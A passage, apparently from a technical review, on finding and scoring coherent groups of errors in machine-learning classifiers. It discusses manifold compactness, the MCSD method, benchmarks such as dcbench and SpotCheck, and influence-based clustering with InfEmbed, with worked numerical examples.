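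Network researchers check for splits in a group directly. *Real-Time Community Detection in Large Social Networks on a Laptop* (2016) defines a group's cohesiveness as the lowest conductance of any part of it, so a group made of two clumps with no links between them has a cohesiveness of zero. An evaluator who uses manifold compactness can run a simpler check by keeping only the links inside the group and counting the separate pieces.

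The score can also be misleadingly low when a model fails at random on some members of a cluster. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images includes a cluster of 200 wet-road images, and the model is wrong on a random 60 of them. Each error's ten nearest neighbours are all wet-road images, but only 59 of the other 199 images in the cluster are errors, so the score is 10 × 59/199, or about 3.0. The errors share a visible trait and may share one cause, yet they score far below the two unrelated clumps. All 200 wet-road images together would score 10. Comparing the score with chance helps, since 60 images drawn at random from the whole dataset would score only 0.06.

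In the warehouse example, suppose the parcels with red tape form a tight cluster of 200 among the 2,000 damaged ones, and the plastic-wrapped parcels form another cluster of the same size. The classifier misses 20 parcels with red tape, which score 10 × 19/199 = 0.95, and 80 plastic-wrapped parcels, which score 10 × 79/199 = 3.97. A group made up of all the errors in a tight cluster, and no others, therefore scores about ten times the error rate in that cluster. The red tape errors score about what the classifier's usual error rate of 10% predicts, and the plastic-wrap errors score about four times as much.

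Dividing by the chance value removes this difference. The chance values are 0.095 and 0.395, so both groups score about ten times the chance value. This ratio reflects only that each cluster is a tenth of the data. To tell whether the classifier is weak on a cluster, the evaluator still has to count the classifier's successes in that cluster.

Near-duplicates also inflate the score. If the warehouse camera takes twelve pictures of each parcel in quick succession and the classifier misses four unrelated parcels, that makes 48 errors. Each picture's ten nearest neighbours are other pictures of the same parcel, so the group scores 10 even though it contains only four independent mistakes. Keeping one picture per parcel before building the graph solves this. The same fix works for frames from one video and for copied-and-pasted comments.

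### MCSD, a search for compact groups of errors

Yu and colleagues also use the score to find groups. Their slice discovery method, MCSD (Manifold Compactness based error Slice Discovery), combines loss and compactness into one quantity and searches for the group that maximizes it.

It starts by computing each held-out input's embedding and loss, and builds the nearest-neighbour graph. Each input i then gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it is in the group and 0 that it is not. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, chooses the weights to maximise

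Σ wᵢlᵢ + λ × Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the loss. The first sum is the total loss in the group. The second is the number of links inside it, since a link counts fully only if both of its ends have a weight of 1. The coefficient λ sets how much a link is worth compared with loss. The weights may add up to at most αn, where α is the largest share of the data that the group may contain. Finally, MCSD ranks the inputs by weight and returns the top αn.

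The steps so far all use the validation data. To test the group on new data, the team trains a small neural network to recognise its members and applies it to the test set. To find another group, they remove the first from the validation data and search again. Because the search needs only a loss, it also works for tasks such as detecting pedestrians, which Domino and PlaneSpot can't handle.

Suppose a confident mistake has a loss of 4.6 and an easy success has a loss of 0.11. Replacing the mistake with the success lowers the group's score by about 4.5. At λ = 2 each link adds 2, so the swap raises the score overall if the success brings at least three more links. At λ = 0.5 it would need about nine. With a high λ, the group therefore takes in whatever inputs lie in a region of the embedding, including those the model got right. The blond group's accuracy is 33.8%, so the model got about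 a third of its members right.

Including neighbouring successes in the group is an advantage, because methods that return only errors make the red tape mistake more likely. The group then gives a more accurate picture of the region, though still a biased one, because the search selects high-loss examples where it can.

MCSD will return a compact group from almost any dataset. If someone shuffled the losses among the photographs at random and ran the search with a high λ, it would still find a group that scored far above the compactness expected by chance. The compactness of a group that MCSD found is therefore no evidence of a weakness, but low accuracy on the group is, provided it is measured on data the search did not use, as it was for the blond group.

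The search also always selects as much data as α allows. Losses and links never lower a group's score, so if the weights add up to less than αn, raising a weight increases the score. With α at 5%, MCSD returns 5% of the data whether the real weak spot covers 2%, covers 15%, or doesn't exist.

### The proofs

Yu and colleagues prove that MCSD also keeps the group apart from its surroundings, although its objective counts only links inside the group. The proof relies on every input having exactly k outgoing links. With k = 10, a group of 50 inputs has 500 such links. If 405 of them stay inside the group, 95 leave it, and each additional link inside means one fewer that leaves. Maximising the links inside the group is therefore the same as minimising the links that leave it, and an explicit penalty for the latter would only act like a larger λ.

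The result covers only one direction, because the sum leaves out links from outsiders to members. For example, a cluster of 150 similar images might have 50 packed tightly in the middle. Their nearest neighbours can all be among the 50, which gives a score of 10, even though the surrounding 100 images link to them. The 50 then look well separated but are an arbitrary part of the larger cluster.

An input is either in the group or not, so the evaluator wants weights of 0 and 1, but the search allows weights in between because this makes the problem easier to optimise. Yu and colleagues claim that a best solution with whole-number weights exists if all the inputs can be ordered so that no two consecutive ones are linked. They argue this by going through the order and shifting weight between the two inputs in each consecutive pair. Because the two inputs aren't linked, the objective changes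 at a constant rate during the shift. That rate should be zero at a best solution, so the shift can continue until one of the weights reaches 0 or 1. Such an order is easy to find when there are thousands of inputs with only ten links each.

However, the condition is not sufficient. Suppose six inputs with equal losses form two separate triangles, with k = 2 and room for two members. An order that alternates between the triangles meets the condition. The best whole-number choice is two corners of the same triangle, whose links, one in each direction, contribute 2. Weights of 2/3 on all three corners of a triangle also add up to two, but its six links then contribute 6 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/3. The proof omits pairs in which one input already has a weight of zero. Weight can only move towards that input, so the objective may fall and the rate need not be zero.

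The argument does work for two unlinked inputs that both have fractional weights. Applying it repeatedly leaves fractional weights only on inputs that are all linked to one another. If each input has k links, at most 2k + 1 inputs can keep fractional weights. For k = 10 that is 21, in a group that often has 150 or more members, so the error affects the edge of the group more than its core.

Linking each point to itself can also repair this. If all losses are equal, MCSD is a version of a well-known problem, finding the most densely linked group of a given size. In *On Densest k-Subgraph Mining and Diagonal Loading*, Lu, Sidiropoulos and Konar (2024) prove that, for graphs whose links have no direction, adding these self-links ensures that at least one best solution has whole-number weights for every group size. *The Vertex-Attribute-Constrained Densest k-Subgraph Problem* (2025) extends this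 to links of different strengths and shows that the self-link must be at least as strong as the strongest link.

For whole-number weights, the self-links add the same amount to every group of a given size, so they don't change which group is best. Fractional weights gain less because a fraction such as 2/3 shrinks when squared. In the triangle example, self-links raise the score of the whole-number choice from 2 to 4 and that of the fractional choice from 8/3 to 4, so the fractional choice no longer scores higher. The same fix works for MCSD, where the losses add only a linear term.

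Finding the densest group is still hard. Lu and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, and that even good approximations are hard to guarantee. On a large dataset, an optimisation program may find a good group without being able to prove that it is the best.

### Sensitivity to the settings

The evaluator has to choose λ, the group size and k. Yu and colleagues varied each of them on the blond photographs, where the standard settings are λ = 2, α = 0.05 and k = 10. The effect of λ was large:

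| λ | Accuracy on the group | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 2.94 |
| 0.5 | 19.6% | 3.36 |
| 0.8 | 18.1% | 3.71 |
| 1.0 | 19.6% | 4.85 |
| 1.5 | 30.1% | 7.14 |
| 2.0 | 33.8% | 8.09 |
| 2.5 | 39.9% | 7.93 |
| 3.0 | 45.1% | 7.99 |

The most surprising result is in the first row, where λ = 0 and the search takes the photographs with the highest loss. The classifier gets more than a fifth of the blond photographs wrong, so the top 5% on the validation data must all be errors. Yet its accuracy on the test photographs that the trained network matched to this group was 27.8%, higher than at λ = 0.8. A little compactness therefore helps find errors as well as patterns, probably because a group with some coherence is easier to recognise in new data than a jumble of mistakes.

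When λ is above 0.8, the two aims conflict, and accuracy on the group rises with λ. To choose a value, the team splits the validation data in half, searches one half and tests the group on the other. They take the λ that gives the highest compactness, as long as accuracy on the group is clearly below overall accuracy. For image classification, they require a gap of at least 15 percentage points.

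This procedure tunes MCSD on the same score that the team then uses to compare it with other methods. On the blond photographs, Domino's group scores 6.07 and Spotlight's 5.71. MCSD beats both at λ = 1.5 or more and loses to both at λ = 1 or less, although from λ = 0.5 to λ = 1 its groups have lower accuracy than theirs. Its lead in compactness therefore depends partly on the chosen λ. The comparison on dcbench, a benchmark with known groups, avoids this problem because λ stays at 1 throughout. Konforti and colleagues describe MCSD in their review of earlier work but leave it out of their own tests.

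The effect of group size is easier to interpret with the chance value alongside, which is about ten times α:

| Share of the data (α) | Accuracy on the group | Compactness | Chance value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 46.2% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 19.2% | 3.31 | 0.1 |
| 3% | 22.8% | 5.84 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 33.8% | 8.09 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 48.9% | 8.07 | 1.0 |
| 15% | 49.4% | 7.60 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 56.6% | 7.40 | 2.0 |
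| 30% | 67.7% | 7.54 | 3.0 |

From 5% upwards, compactness hardly changes, but a growing part of it is due to group size alone. The group achieves 80% of the possible improvement over chance at 5%, (8.09 − 0.5)/(10 − 0.5), but only 65% at 30%. The 30% group's accuracy is also within nine points of the overall figure, so it has lost most of what distinguished it as an error group. Yu and colleagues set α by experience, at 5% for validation sets of fewer than 5,000 inputs and 1% for larger ones, and leave a better rule to future work. An evaluator without labels has no obvious way to tell which row describes the real weak spot.

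To compare values of k, the team rescaled all scores to a maximum of 10. Compactness is 4.16 at k = 3 and 5.01 at k = 5, stays between 7.6 and 8.13 from k = 10 to k = 30, and falls to 5.66 at k = 100. The team kept k = 10 because k = 15 is only slightly better and takes more computation.

The scores at small k are probably low mainly because fewer links are counted, rather than because the graph is worse. A member can contribute at most k links, each worth λ, so halving k has much the same effect as halving λ. If λ stayed at 2, the run with k = 5 should resemble the one with k = 10 and λ = 1. Their accuracies are indeed close, at 20.3% and 19.6%, as are their scores, at 5.01 and 4.85. An evaluator who changes k should therefore adjust λ as well. The drop at k = 100 is probably due to the size of the groups. A group with 5% of the blond photographs has around 150 members, so each would need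 two thirds of the group among its nearest neighbours to reach the maximum.

### Other embeddings and running time

The team repeated the CelebA searches with two other networks in place of the standard version of CLIP. One was a CLIP model with a different design, ResNet-50. The other was a ResNet-50 trained only to classify the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Method | Blond: accuracy | Blond: compactness | Not blond: accuracy | Not blond: compactness |
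|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD, standard CLIP | 33.8% | 8.09 | 75.7% | 5.54 |
| MCSD, CLIP ResNet-50 | 29.3% | 8.77 | 71.7% | 5.38 |
| MCSD, ImageNet ResNet-50 | 32.8% | 7.22 | 67.0% | 4.75 |
| Domino | 34.6% | 6.07 | 82.1% | 3.58 |
| Spotlight | 26.3% | 5.71 | 65.9% | 3.35 |
| PlaneSpot | 68.4% | 2.92 | 93.6% | 1.13 |

With all three networks, MCSD finds groups that are more compact than its rivals' and have accuracies well below the overall 76.4% and 98.2%. A compactness score depends on the graph used to compute it, so 8.77 and 8.09 are comparable only if they come from the same graph. Similar scores also don't mean that the three searches returned the same people. All three networks were trained on everyday photographs, which suits them to celebrity faces. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about X-rays or parcels on a belt, where such a network may miss the differences that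 matter.

MCSD is slower than its rivals, but it took under three minutes in both tests. On the 3,056 blond validation photographs it took 39 seconds, compared with 17 for Spotlight, 7 for PlaneSpot and 1.3 for Domino. On the other 16,811 it took 171 seconds, compared with 93 for Spotlight, 45 for PlaneSpot and 26 for Domino. Building the graph took less than a tenth of the time in both cases, and the optimisation took most of the rest. Choosing λ adds more time, because the team tries seven values and each needs its own search.

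For very large datasets, Yu and colleagues suggest searching a random sample. This saves time but makes small weak spots harder to detect. If a model fails on a cluster of 40 images and the evaluator keeps a tenth of the data, about four of the 40 remain. Each then has at most three neighbours from the cluster, so the score can't exceed 3, however alike the images are.

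## Checking the measures against known groups

A high compactness score can come from a single pattern, several unrelated patterns or near-duplicates, so researchers need independent evidence that a group of errors belongs together. Most use known groups for this. They take data whose traits are already labelled, or train a model to fail on a chosen group, and check whether a slice discovery method finds that group. The same labels can test a coherence score, which should be higher for groups that share a labelled trait than for groups that don't.

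People can also inspect the discovered groups, but Stanford AI Lab points out that their judgements are subjective, don't scale beyond a few models, and can't reveal a weak group that the method missed. To count the misses, an evaluator has to know in advance which groups the method should find.

### Planted groups in real data

When Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced Domino, they also built a large check of this kind. They start from a dataset with detailed labels, such as CelebA or ImageNet, and pick a task for the classifier and a labelled group. Then they alter the training data so that the classifier will probably do badly on the group, in one of three ways that mirror their three common reasons for weak groups:

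- For a rare group, they cut its share of its class to between 1% and 10%.
- For a correlation group, they make the right answer go together with an irrelevant trait. The known group consists of the inputs that break this link.
- For a noisy-label group, they give between 1% and 30% of its members a wrong label.

They keep a trained classifier only if its accuracy on the group falls short by at least ten points, their usual threshold. Their full check has 1,235 settings and includes chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. A public part of it, dcbench, has become the usual benchmark. Yu and colleagues count 886 settings in dcbench: 520 with correlation groups from CelebA, 118 with rare groups from ImageNet, and 248 with noisy-label groups, also from ImageNet. Each setting has a classifier, validation data for the search and test data for scoring.

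The usual score is precision at k, the share of the k top-ranked members of a discovered group that belong to the known group. Suppose the known group is the plastic-wrapped parcels, which make up a tenth of the warehouse's photographs of damaged parcels. If six of the ten top-ranked parcels are wrapped in plastic, precision at 10 is 60%, compared with 10% by chance. Yu and colleagues also report precision at 25 and average precision, which combines the results for many values of k.

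Precision at 10 depends only on the first ten items in the list. If the top ten parcels are all wrapped in plastic, the score is 100%, even if the list contains no other plastic-wrapped parcel. The score also tends to rise with the number of groups a method returns, because Eyuboglu and colleagues compare each known group with whichever discovered group fits it best. If a method returned ten random groups of parcels, the best of them would have a precision at 10 of about 26% on average, compared with 10% for a single random group.

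Domino recovered 36% of the 1,235 known groups, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%. With trained classifiers, searching CLIP's embedding of everyday photographs instead of the classifier's own embedding raised precision at 10 by almost 15 points. The difference was much smaller for correlation groups, probably because when a classifier relies on an irrelevant trait, its embedding also encodes that trait.

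A method can score well on precision at k without measuring how similar the inputs are, as one of the team's baselines shows. This baseline sorts the inputs only by their right answer and the classifier's answer, so all false alarms land in one group and all misses in another. On correlation groups it did better than Domino's clustering. This is probably because, when a classifier has learned an irrelevant link, most of its mistakes of one type occur on the inputs that break the link, so the type of mistake is enough to find them.

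A benchmark for text has a similar weakness. Hua, Jin and colleagues, in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, list 38 features of sentences, such as negation, the passive voice or the mention of a religion. For each test, they plant the misclassified sentences that have one feature among an equal number of random sentences, then see how many of the planted sentences a method puts into its error groups. But all of the planted sentences are errors, while most of the random ones are not, so a method can score well without detecting the feature. Suppose the classifier is 80% accurate and there are 100 sentences of each kind. A method that returned every error would find all 100 planted sentences and about 20 others, for a recall of 100% and a precision of about 83%.

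### SpotCheck

On real data, a discovered group that matches no known group may still be a real weakness. Plumb and colleagues avoid this problem with SpotCheck, which generates its own images. Each image shows simple shapes on a plain or speckled background, and the classifier has to tell whether there is a square. The program sets every colour, size and texture, so the team knows every feature that varies.

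The team plants one to three weak groups in each classifier by giving every image in those groups the wrong label in the training data. A group might be all the images with a speckled background, a striped blue square and orange text. The classifiers are about 99% accurate outside the planted groups and almost always wrong inside them.

Unlike precision at k, the scoring takes coverage into account. A returned group counts as part of a planted group if at least 80% of its images belong to the planted group. The method has found the planted group if such parts together cover at least 80% of it. Suppose a planted group has 200 images. A method returns one group of 90 images, 81 of them planted, and a separate group of 100 images, 85 of them planted. Both count, and together they cover 166 of the 200 images, or 83%, so the method has found the group. If the second group had only 75 planted images,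 it would not count, and the first alone would cover about 40%.

The discovery rate is the share of planted groups that a method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of its returned groups that match no planted group. The team tested PlaneSpot, Spotlight, Domino and the decision-tree method Barlow on 100 classifiers. They then planted groups such as "elephants with people" in classifiers for real photographs from COCO, a large labelled collection, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

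| Method | Discovery rate, drawn images | False discovery rate, drawn images | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The false discovery rates make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they exclude every classifier for which the method found no planted group. On photographs, the best method found fewer than half of the planted groups, even with the easier thresholds.

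All four methods did worse when a classifier had more planted groups, and all but Spotlight did worse on groups that took more features to describe. The results also depended heavily on the methods' settings. In a tuning run, Spotlight found 88% of the planted groups when its minimum group size was 1% or 2% of the data, but only about half at 0.5% or 4%. An evaluator who doesn't already know the groups can't tune the setting this way.

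The methods often merge separate weaknesses, which is the most relevant finding for coherence. Among the planted groups that PlaneSpot missed, on average 57% of the images were in returned groups that mixed several planted ones, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. The team looked at ten of PlaneSpot's worst cases. In eight, they could easily see the planted groups as separate clusters on its two-dimensional map, so the fault lay in the clustering and not in the embedding. Manifold compactness would not detect this mistake, because two tight clumps score as high as one.

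SpotCheck's planted groups are also easier to find than many real ones. The classifier fails on nearly every image in them, so the errors and the group are almost the same set. Compactness is lower when the model fails on a random third of a cluster's images, but SpotCheck has no clusters like this.

Milder ways of planting weaknesses often failed. When Plumb and colleagues mislabeled a random half of the images in each group, the intended weaknesses appeared in 36 of 50 classifiers. When they mislabeled 30%, the highest rate in the noisy-label settings of Eyuboglu and colleagues, the weaknesses appeared in only five. When they left the groups out of the training data, the weaknesses never appeared. Their images were drawn shapes, but Yu and colleagues ran into a similar problem with the photographs in dcbench. Some dcbench classifiers did better on a planted group than overall, so Yu's team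 used only the worst group in each setting.

### Narrower groups in CelebA and CheXpert

Yu and colleagues also tested the coherence scores without searching for errors. They reasoned that a more narrowly defined group should be more coherent, so blond men should score better than all blond people or all men. They used two traits in CelebA and two in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Because compactness depends on group size, they drew 20 random samples of 150 inputs from each group and averaged the scores.

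| Group (CelebA / CheXpert) | CelebA compactness | CelebA variance | CheXpert compactness | CheXpert variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.07 | 42.9 | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| Blond / ill | 0.35 | 36.2 | 0.12 | 10.1 |
| Not blond / healthy | 0.08 | 43.6 | 0.07 | 9.4 |
| Men | 0.17 | 42.5 | 0.08 | 9.8 |
| Women | 0.13 | 38.3 | 0.08 | 9.0 |
| Blond men / ill men | 3.19 | 39.6 | 0.15 | 9.5 |
| Blond women / ill women | 0.38 | 35.2 | 0.17 | 10.1 |
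| Men, not blond / healthy men | 0.18 | 42.5 | 0.09 | 9.9 |
| Women, not blond / healthy women | 0.15 | 38.8 | 0.09 | 8.6 |

Each dataset has twelve steps from a group to a narrower one. Compactness rises at all twelve in CelebA and at eleven in CheXpert, where the remaining step, from everyone to healthy patients, is a tie. Variance should fall at each step, but it falls at only eight in CelebA and five in CheXpert. For example, it rises from 36.2 for blond people to 39.6 for blond men. Mean absolute deviation, median absolute deviation and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) should also fall, but each rises at four of the CelebA steps.

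Some of the rises in compactness are too small to mean much. A sample of 150 with a score of 0.08 contains 12 links, so chance moves an average over 20 samples by about 0.005. Two of the CelebA rises and four of the CheXpert rises are only 0.01.

A short calculation shows how much a rise proves. Let C be the compactness of a whole group of N inputs, which then has N × C links inside it. A random sample of 150 keeps a link only if it includes both ends, and the probability of that is (150 × 149)/(N × (N − 1)). Multiplying the two and dividing by 150 gives

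expected score of the sample = 149 × C/(N − 1).

The score therefore rises from a broad group to a narrow one exactly when

C(narrow) > C(broad) × (N(narrow) − 1)/(N(broad) − 1).

The right-hand side is the expected compactness of a random subset of the broad group, equal in size to the narrow group. The narrow group passes if it is more clustered than that. This is a weak test, because a group defined by any trait that affects the embedding should pass, whether or not the group is coherent in any useful sense.

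The largest rise in the table, from 0.35 for blond people to 3.19 for blond men, illustrates this. If the samples came from the validation set, which has 3,056 blond people, the formula gives the blond group a compactness of about 7.2. Going by their share of the training data, about 170 of these people are men. Their compactness is only about 3.6, so most of a blond man's ten nearest neighbours are not blond men. The samples' score still rises ninefold, because the group is about eighteen times smaller while its compactness only halves.

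A group whose members share no single trait can also pass. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images contains two unrelated tight clusters of 200 images each. Samples from the whole dataset score 0.15 on average, while samples from the two clusters combined average 149 × 10/399, or about 3.7.

Variance fails even this easy test, because blond men are more spread out than a random sample of blond people. That need not be a fault in variance, since the test assumes that every narrower description gives a more coherent group, which may not hold. Nearly all the blond people are women, and their photographs resemble one another, so the few men can easily be the more varied group. Similarly, "not blond" covers black, brown and grey hair, and it is not obvious that this group should be more coherent than everyone together. The test does show that compactness responds to labelled traits more reliably than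 variance does.

### Do compactness and precision agree?

Stronger evidence would be that compact groups of errors tend to match known groups. Yu and colleagues ran four methods on dcbench and reported both scores, averaged over the settings of each type:

| Method | Correlation: precision at 10 | Correlation: compactness | Rare: precision at 10 | Rare: compactness | Noisy label: precision at 10 | Noisy label: compactness |
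|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4% | 6.22 | 61.1% | 7.81 | 60.6% | 8.71 |
| Domino | 36.2% | 4.14 | 52.5% | 4.06 | 51.7% | 5.53 |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 4.78 | 28.7% | 2.67 | 43.2% | 4.20 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 2.93 | 18.1% | 1.59 | 29.4% | 3.30 |

For rare and noisy-label groups, both scores rank the methods in the same order. For correlation groups, the two scores rank Domino and Spotlight in opposite orders. Yu and colleagues conclude that compactness is suitable for comparing methods even when there are no known groups.

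The table supports this only modestly. MCSD maximises compactness directly, so we would expect it to rank first on that score. Two random rankings of the other three methods would agree one time in six. The exception also matters because correlation groups make up 59% of the settings.

MCSD's first place on precision is more informative, because its search did not use the known groups' labels. This ranking suggests that looking for compact groups helps find labelled ones, though about four or five of MCSD's top ten inputs came from outside the known group.

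The two scores in the table also correlate fairly well across error types. The rank correlation over all twelve pairs of averages is 0.85, where 1 means identical order and 0 no relation, and it is 0.77 without MCSD. But the averages still come from the same few methods, and a generally good method may well do better on both scores. An evaluator with one group from one method needs to know whether a more compact group is more likely to match a real pattern. A correlation across the 886 individual settings, calculated separately for each method, would help answer this, but Yu and colleagues report only the averages.

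Compactness also may not always track precision. Domino's compactness is almost the same for rare groups (4.06) and correlation groups (4.14), but its precision is 52.5% for rare groups and 36.2% for correlation groups. Yu and colleagues used CLIP's embedding for both the searches and the neighbour graph, so both scores depend on it. Some of the agreement between the scores may come from that shared embedding, and it might be weaker on X-rays or other images that CLIP represents poorly.

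The ranking of the methods depends on the benchmark. PlaneSpot comes last in every column here, but it came first on SpotCheck and on the COCO photographs. PlaneSpot's designers built those two tests, let several returned groups count together, and ran PlaneSpot in the classifier's own embedding. It is unclear which of these differences matters most, but a coherence score that reproduces the ranking on dcbench would contradict the ranking on SpotCheck.

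### A reference list of weak groups

An evaluator can search the labels exhaustively for groups on which a model already does badly, instead of planting a group. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) did this with a publicly available image classifier in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. They tested whether it would recognise the celebrities in CelebA as people, and it did in 94.4% of the 202,599 photographs. It classified many of the rest as "artifact", probably because it was responding to hats.

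The team chose nine traits with two values each, such as hat or no hat and beard or no beard. Single values and pairs of values give 162 groups. A program checked them all and ranked the weak ones by error rate and size. The top five groups all consist of people with hats. The classifier missed 69% of the 2,947 women with hats, the top-ranked group, and 44% of the 9,795 people with hats who are not bald, the fifth-ranked group.

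The team then compared this list with the top group from each of three slice discovery methods, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs in both groups divided by the number in at least one. The index ranged from 0.13 to 0.24 for Domino, from 0.31 to 0.32 for Spotlight, and from 0.11 to 0.16 for the method of Jain and colleagues. Gannamaneni and colleagues call this overlap quite low.

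But the Jaccard index also falls when two groups differ in size. Spotlight's top group has 4,050 photographs, so its index with the 9,795 photographs of people with hats could not exceed 0.41 even if everyone in the group wore a hat. The index of 0.31 implies that the two groups share about 3,280 photographs. People with hats therefore make up about 81% of Spotlight's group, compared with about 5% of the dataset, which would probably count as a success by precision at k.

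Domino's top group seems much more mixed. It has 11,726 members, and by the same calculation only about 36% of them are among the 9,795 people with hats. It also contains 64% of all the people the classifier missed. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that one concept is unlikely to explain so many of a model's errors and that such a group is too general to act on. The data support their argument here, since people with hats account for only about 38% of the misses. Domino's own descriptions of its group, which include "vocalist", "choreographer" and "author", don't mention hats.

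The team also compared sample photographs from each group with samples from the rest of the data. They found it hard to tell what set the top group apart for any of the three methods. This is surprising for Spotlight, because many people in its group wear hats. One reason may be that the team was looking for a combination of traits, such as hat and gender, and not just for hats. The choice of samples may also have contributed. The published samples from Spotlight's group show four missed and four recognised people, although 92% of the group were misses. If hats cause the misses, people with hats make up a smaller share of such a sample than of the whole group.

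The method of Jain and colleagues produced the description "a photo of a person wearing a hat", which correctly names the main trait, but the method's overlap with the list was the lowest of the three. A method can describe a group correctly and still match its members poorly, so the description and the membership need separate checks.

### Patterns without labels

All these checks can detect only patterns that someone thought to label or plant. CelebA labels forty attributes, but none describes the style of a photograph. When Yu and colleagues applied MCSD to people without blond hair, it returned mostly women in photographs that looked like they were from the twentieth century. A check against the labels could confirm that most were women, but would miss the vintage style, which was the more specific pattern.

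A group that matches no label may be incoherent, or its members may share a trait that nobody recorded. To address this problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues added settings with simulated classifiers, whose errors outside the known group are random. Gannamaneni and colleagues concede that the methods they tested may have found weaknesses outside their nine traits. Plumb and colleagues could not calculate a false discovery rate for the COCO photographs for the same reason.

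Labels can also be wrong for the traits they do cover. Gannamaneni and colleagues repeated their search with labels from CLIP in place of CelebA's own, since most datasets have no such labels. The error rate for women with hats appeared to be 38% instead of 69%, because CLIP had put many other people in the group. Correcting for how often CLIP's labels were right raised the estimate to 61%. Without the correction, the worst group on the list was people with hats and pale skin, and CLIP recognises pale skin poorly.

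## Comparing errors by their cause rather than their appearance

Every distance measure depends on the embedding to define similarity. If CLIP places two photographs close together, then variance, silhouette and manifold compactness all count them as similar, regardless of how the tested model handled them. But errors on similar-looking inputs can have different causes, as with the glare and the wrong labels among the plastic-wrapped parcels. A single cause can also produce errors on inputs that look different, as when a smeared lens blurs both a small envelope and a large crate.

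Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, show how much the choice of embedding matters. They studied SAE-large, a model that answers questions by combining facts from two Wikipedia passages. They took 6,947 questions, embedded them in four ways and clustered each set of embeddings:

| What they embedded | Weak cluster | Theme |
|---|---|---|
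| The model's last layer | One, well below average | None apparent |
| The passage | None | – |
| The question | One | Questions ending in "in common" |
| The answer | None | None apparent |

The model and its errors were the same each time, yet an evaluator would have reported a named weakness, an unnamed one, or none. A closeness score can't distinguish between several possible explanations for the cluster without a theme. The model's answer is computed from the last layer, so that layer may group questions on which the model has similar uncertainty, whatever their topic. The questions may also share a trait that nobody noticed. And with ten or more clusters, one could be low by chance.

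### Influence functions

*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, by Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, presents InfEmbed, a method that treats two errors as "wrong for the same reason" if the same training examples helped or harmed the model on both.

To measure this, they use influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example would change if one example were removed from the training data. Retraining the model without each training example in turn would measure the change directly, but would take far too long.

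The estimate needs two ingredients. The first is the gradient of an example's loss, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. Each number gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. The second is the curvature, or Hessian, which describes how steeply the average training loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values. Removing a training example removes its pull on the parameters, so they shift. If the curvature is high, the other examples hold the parameters in place and the shift is small. With N training examples,

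change in test loss ≈ (1/N) × g · H⁻¹g′

where g is the gradient of the test example, g′ the gradient of the removed training example, and H⁻¹ the inverse of the curvature.

For example, a model with one parameter might predict the same weight for every parcel. Training on 100 parcels sets the prediction to their average, 5 kg. The loss is half the squared error, so the curvature is 1 and each gradient is the prediction minus the true weight. One training parcel weighs 15 kg and has a gradient of −10, so removing it should lower the prediction by 0.1 kg, to 4.9 kg. Retraining without it gives 4.899 kg. For a new parcel of 4 kg, whose gradient is 1, the estimated change in loss from the removal is −0.1 and the true change is −0.096, so the heavy parcel harms this prediction. For a new parcel of 8 kg, the removal increases the loss, so the heavy parcel helps.

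The sign of an influence score depends on the convention. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) measures influence on the answer the model gave, not on the right answer. When the model is wrong, a training example with a positive score in that paper is usually harmful under the convention used here.

### From influence to groups

Computing the influence of every training example on an error produces a list as long as the training set. InfEmbed is meant to group errors with similar lists, but lists this long are impractical to cluster, so Wang and colleagues compress them. They find the 100 directions in which the training loss curves most and give each example an embedding with one number per direction. Each number is the component of the example's gradient in that direction, divided by the square root of the curvature there.

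The dot product of two embeddings gives the influence of one example on the other, apart from the constant factor 1/N. Suppose the curvature in some direction is 4 and the two gradients have components 6 and 2. The embeddings then contain 6/√4 = 3 and 2/√4 = 1, whose product is 3, the same as 6 × 2/4.

The team proves that errors with similar embeddings also have similar lists. For two errors with embeddings μ₁ and μ₂ and influence lists E₁ and E₂,

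‖E₁ − E₂‖² ≤ C × ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

where C is the sum of the squared lengths of all the training examples' embeddings. The proof is short. The influences of one training example on the two errors differ by the dot product of its embedding with μ₁ − μ₂. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, and squaring this and adding it up over the training set gives the result. The guarantee holds in one direction only. Two errors can have distant embeddings and similar lists, if the training examples barely differ from zero in the directions that separate them. InfEmbed may then split errors that belong together by its own definition.

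The last step is K-means, which starts with K centres, assigns every test example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. The evaluator then looks for groups with low accuracy. Someone who doesn't know how many groups to ask for can set a rule instead, such as at least 25 examples and at most 40% accuracy. The program then splits the data into three parts and keeps splitting each part the same way until it satisfies the rule or becomes too small. For each low-accuracy group, the program lists the "opponents", the training examples with the most harmful total influence on the group.

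Appearance still plays a part in this. If only the model's last layer counts and the curvature is left out, the similarity of two examples is

((y − p) · (y′ − p′)) × (x · x′)

where x is an example's last-layer embedding, y its right answer and p the predicted probabilities. Suppose the warehouse classifier gives a damaged parcel only a 10% probability of damage. Then y − p is (0.9, −0.9), and the first factor for two such misses is 1.62. For a miss and an equally confident false alarm it is −1.62. InfEmbed therefore favours errors that are of the same type and that the model represents similarly. Gradients from earlier layers add information, but the type of mistake still matters.

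### How well InfEmbed finds known groups

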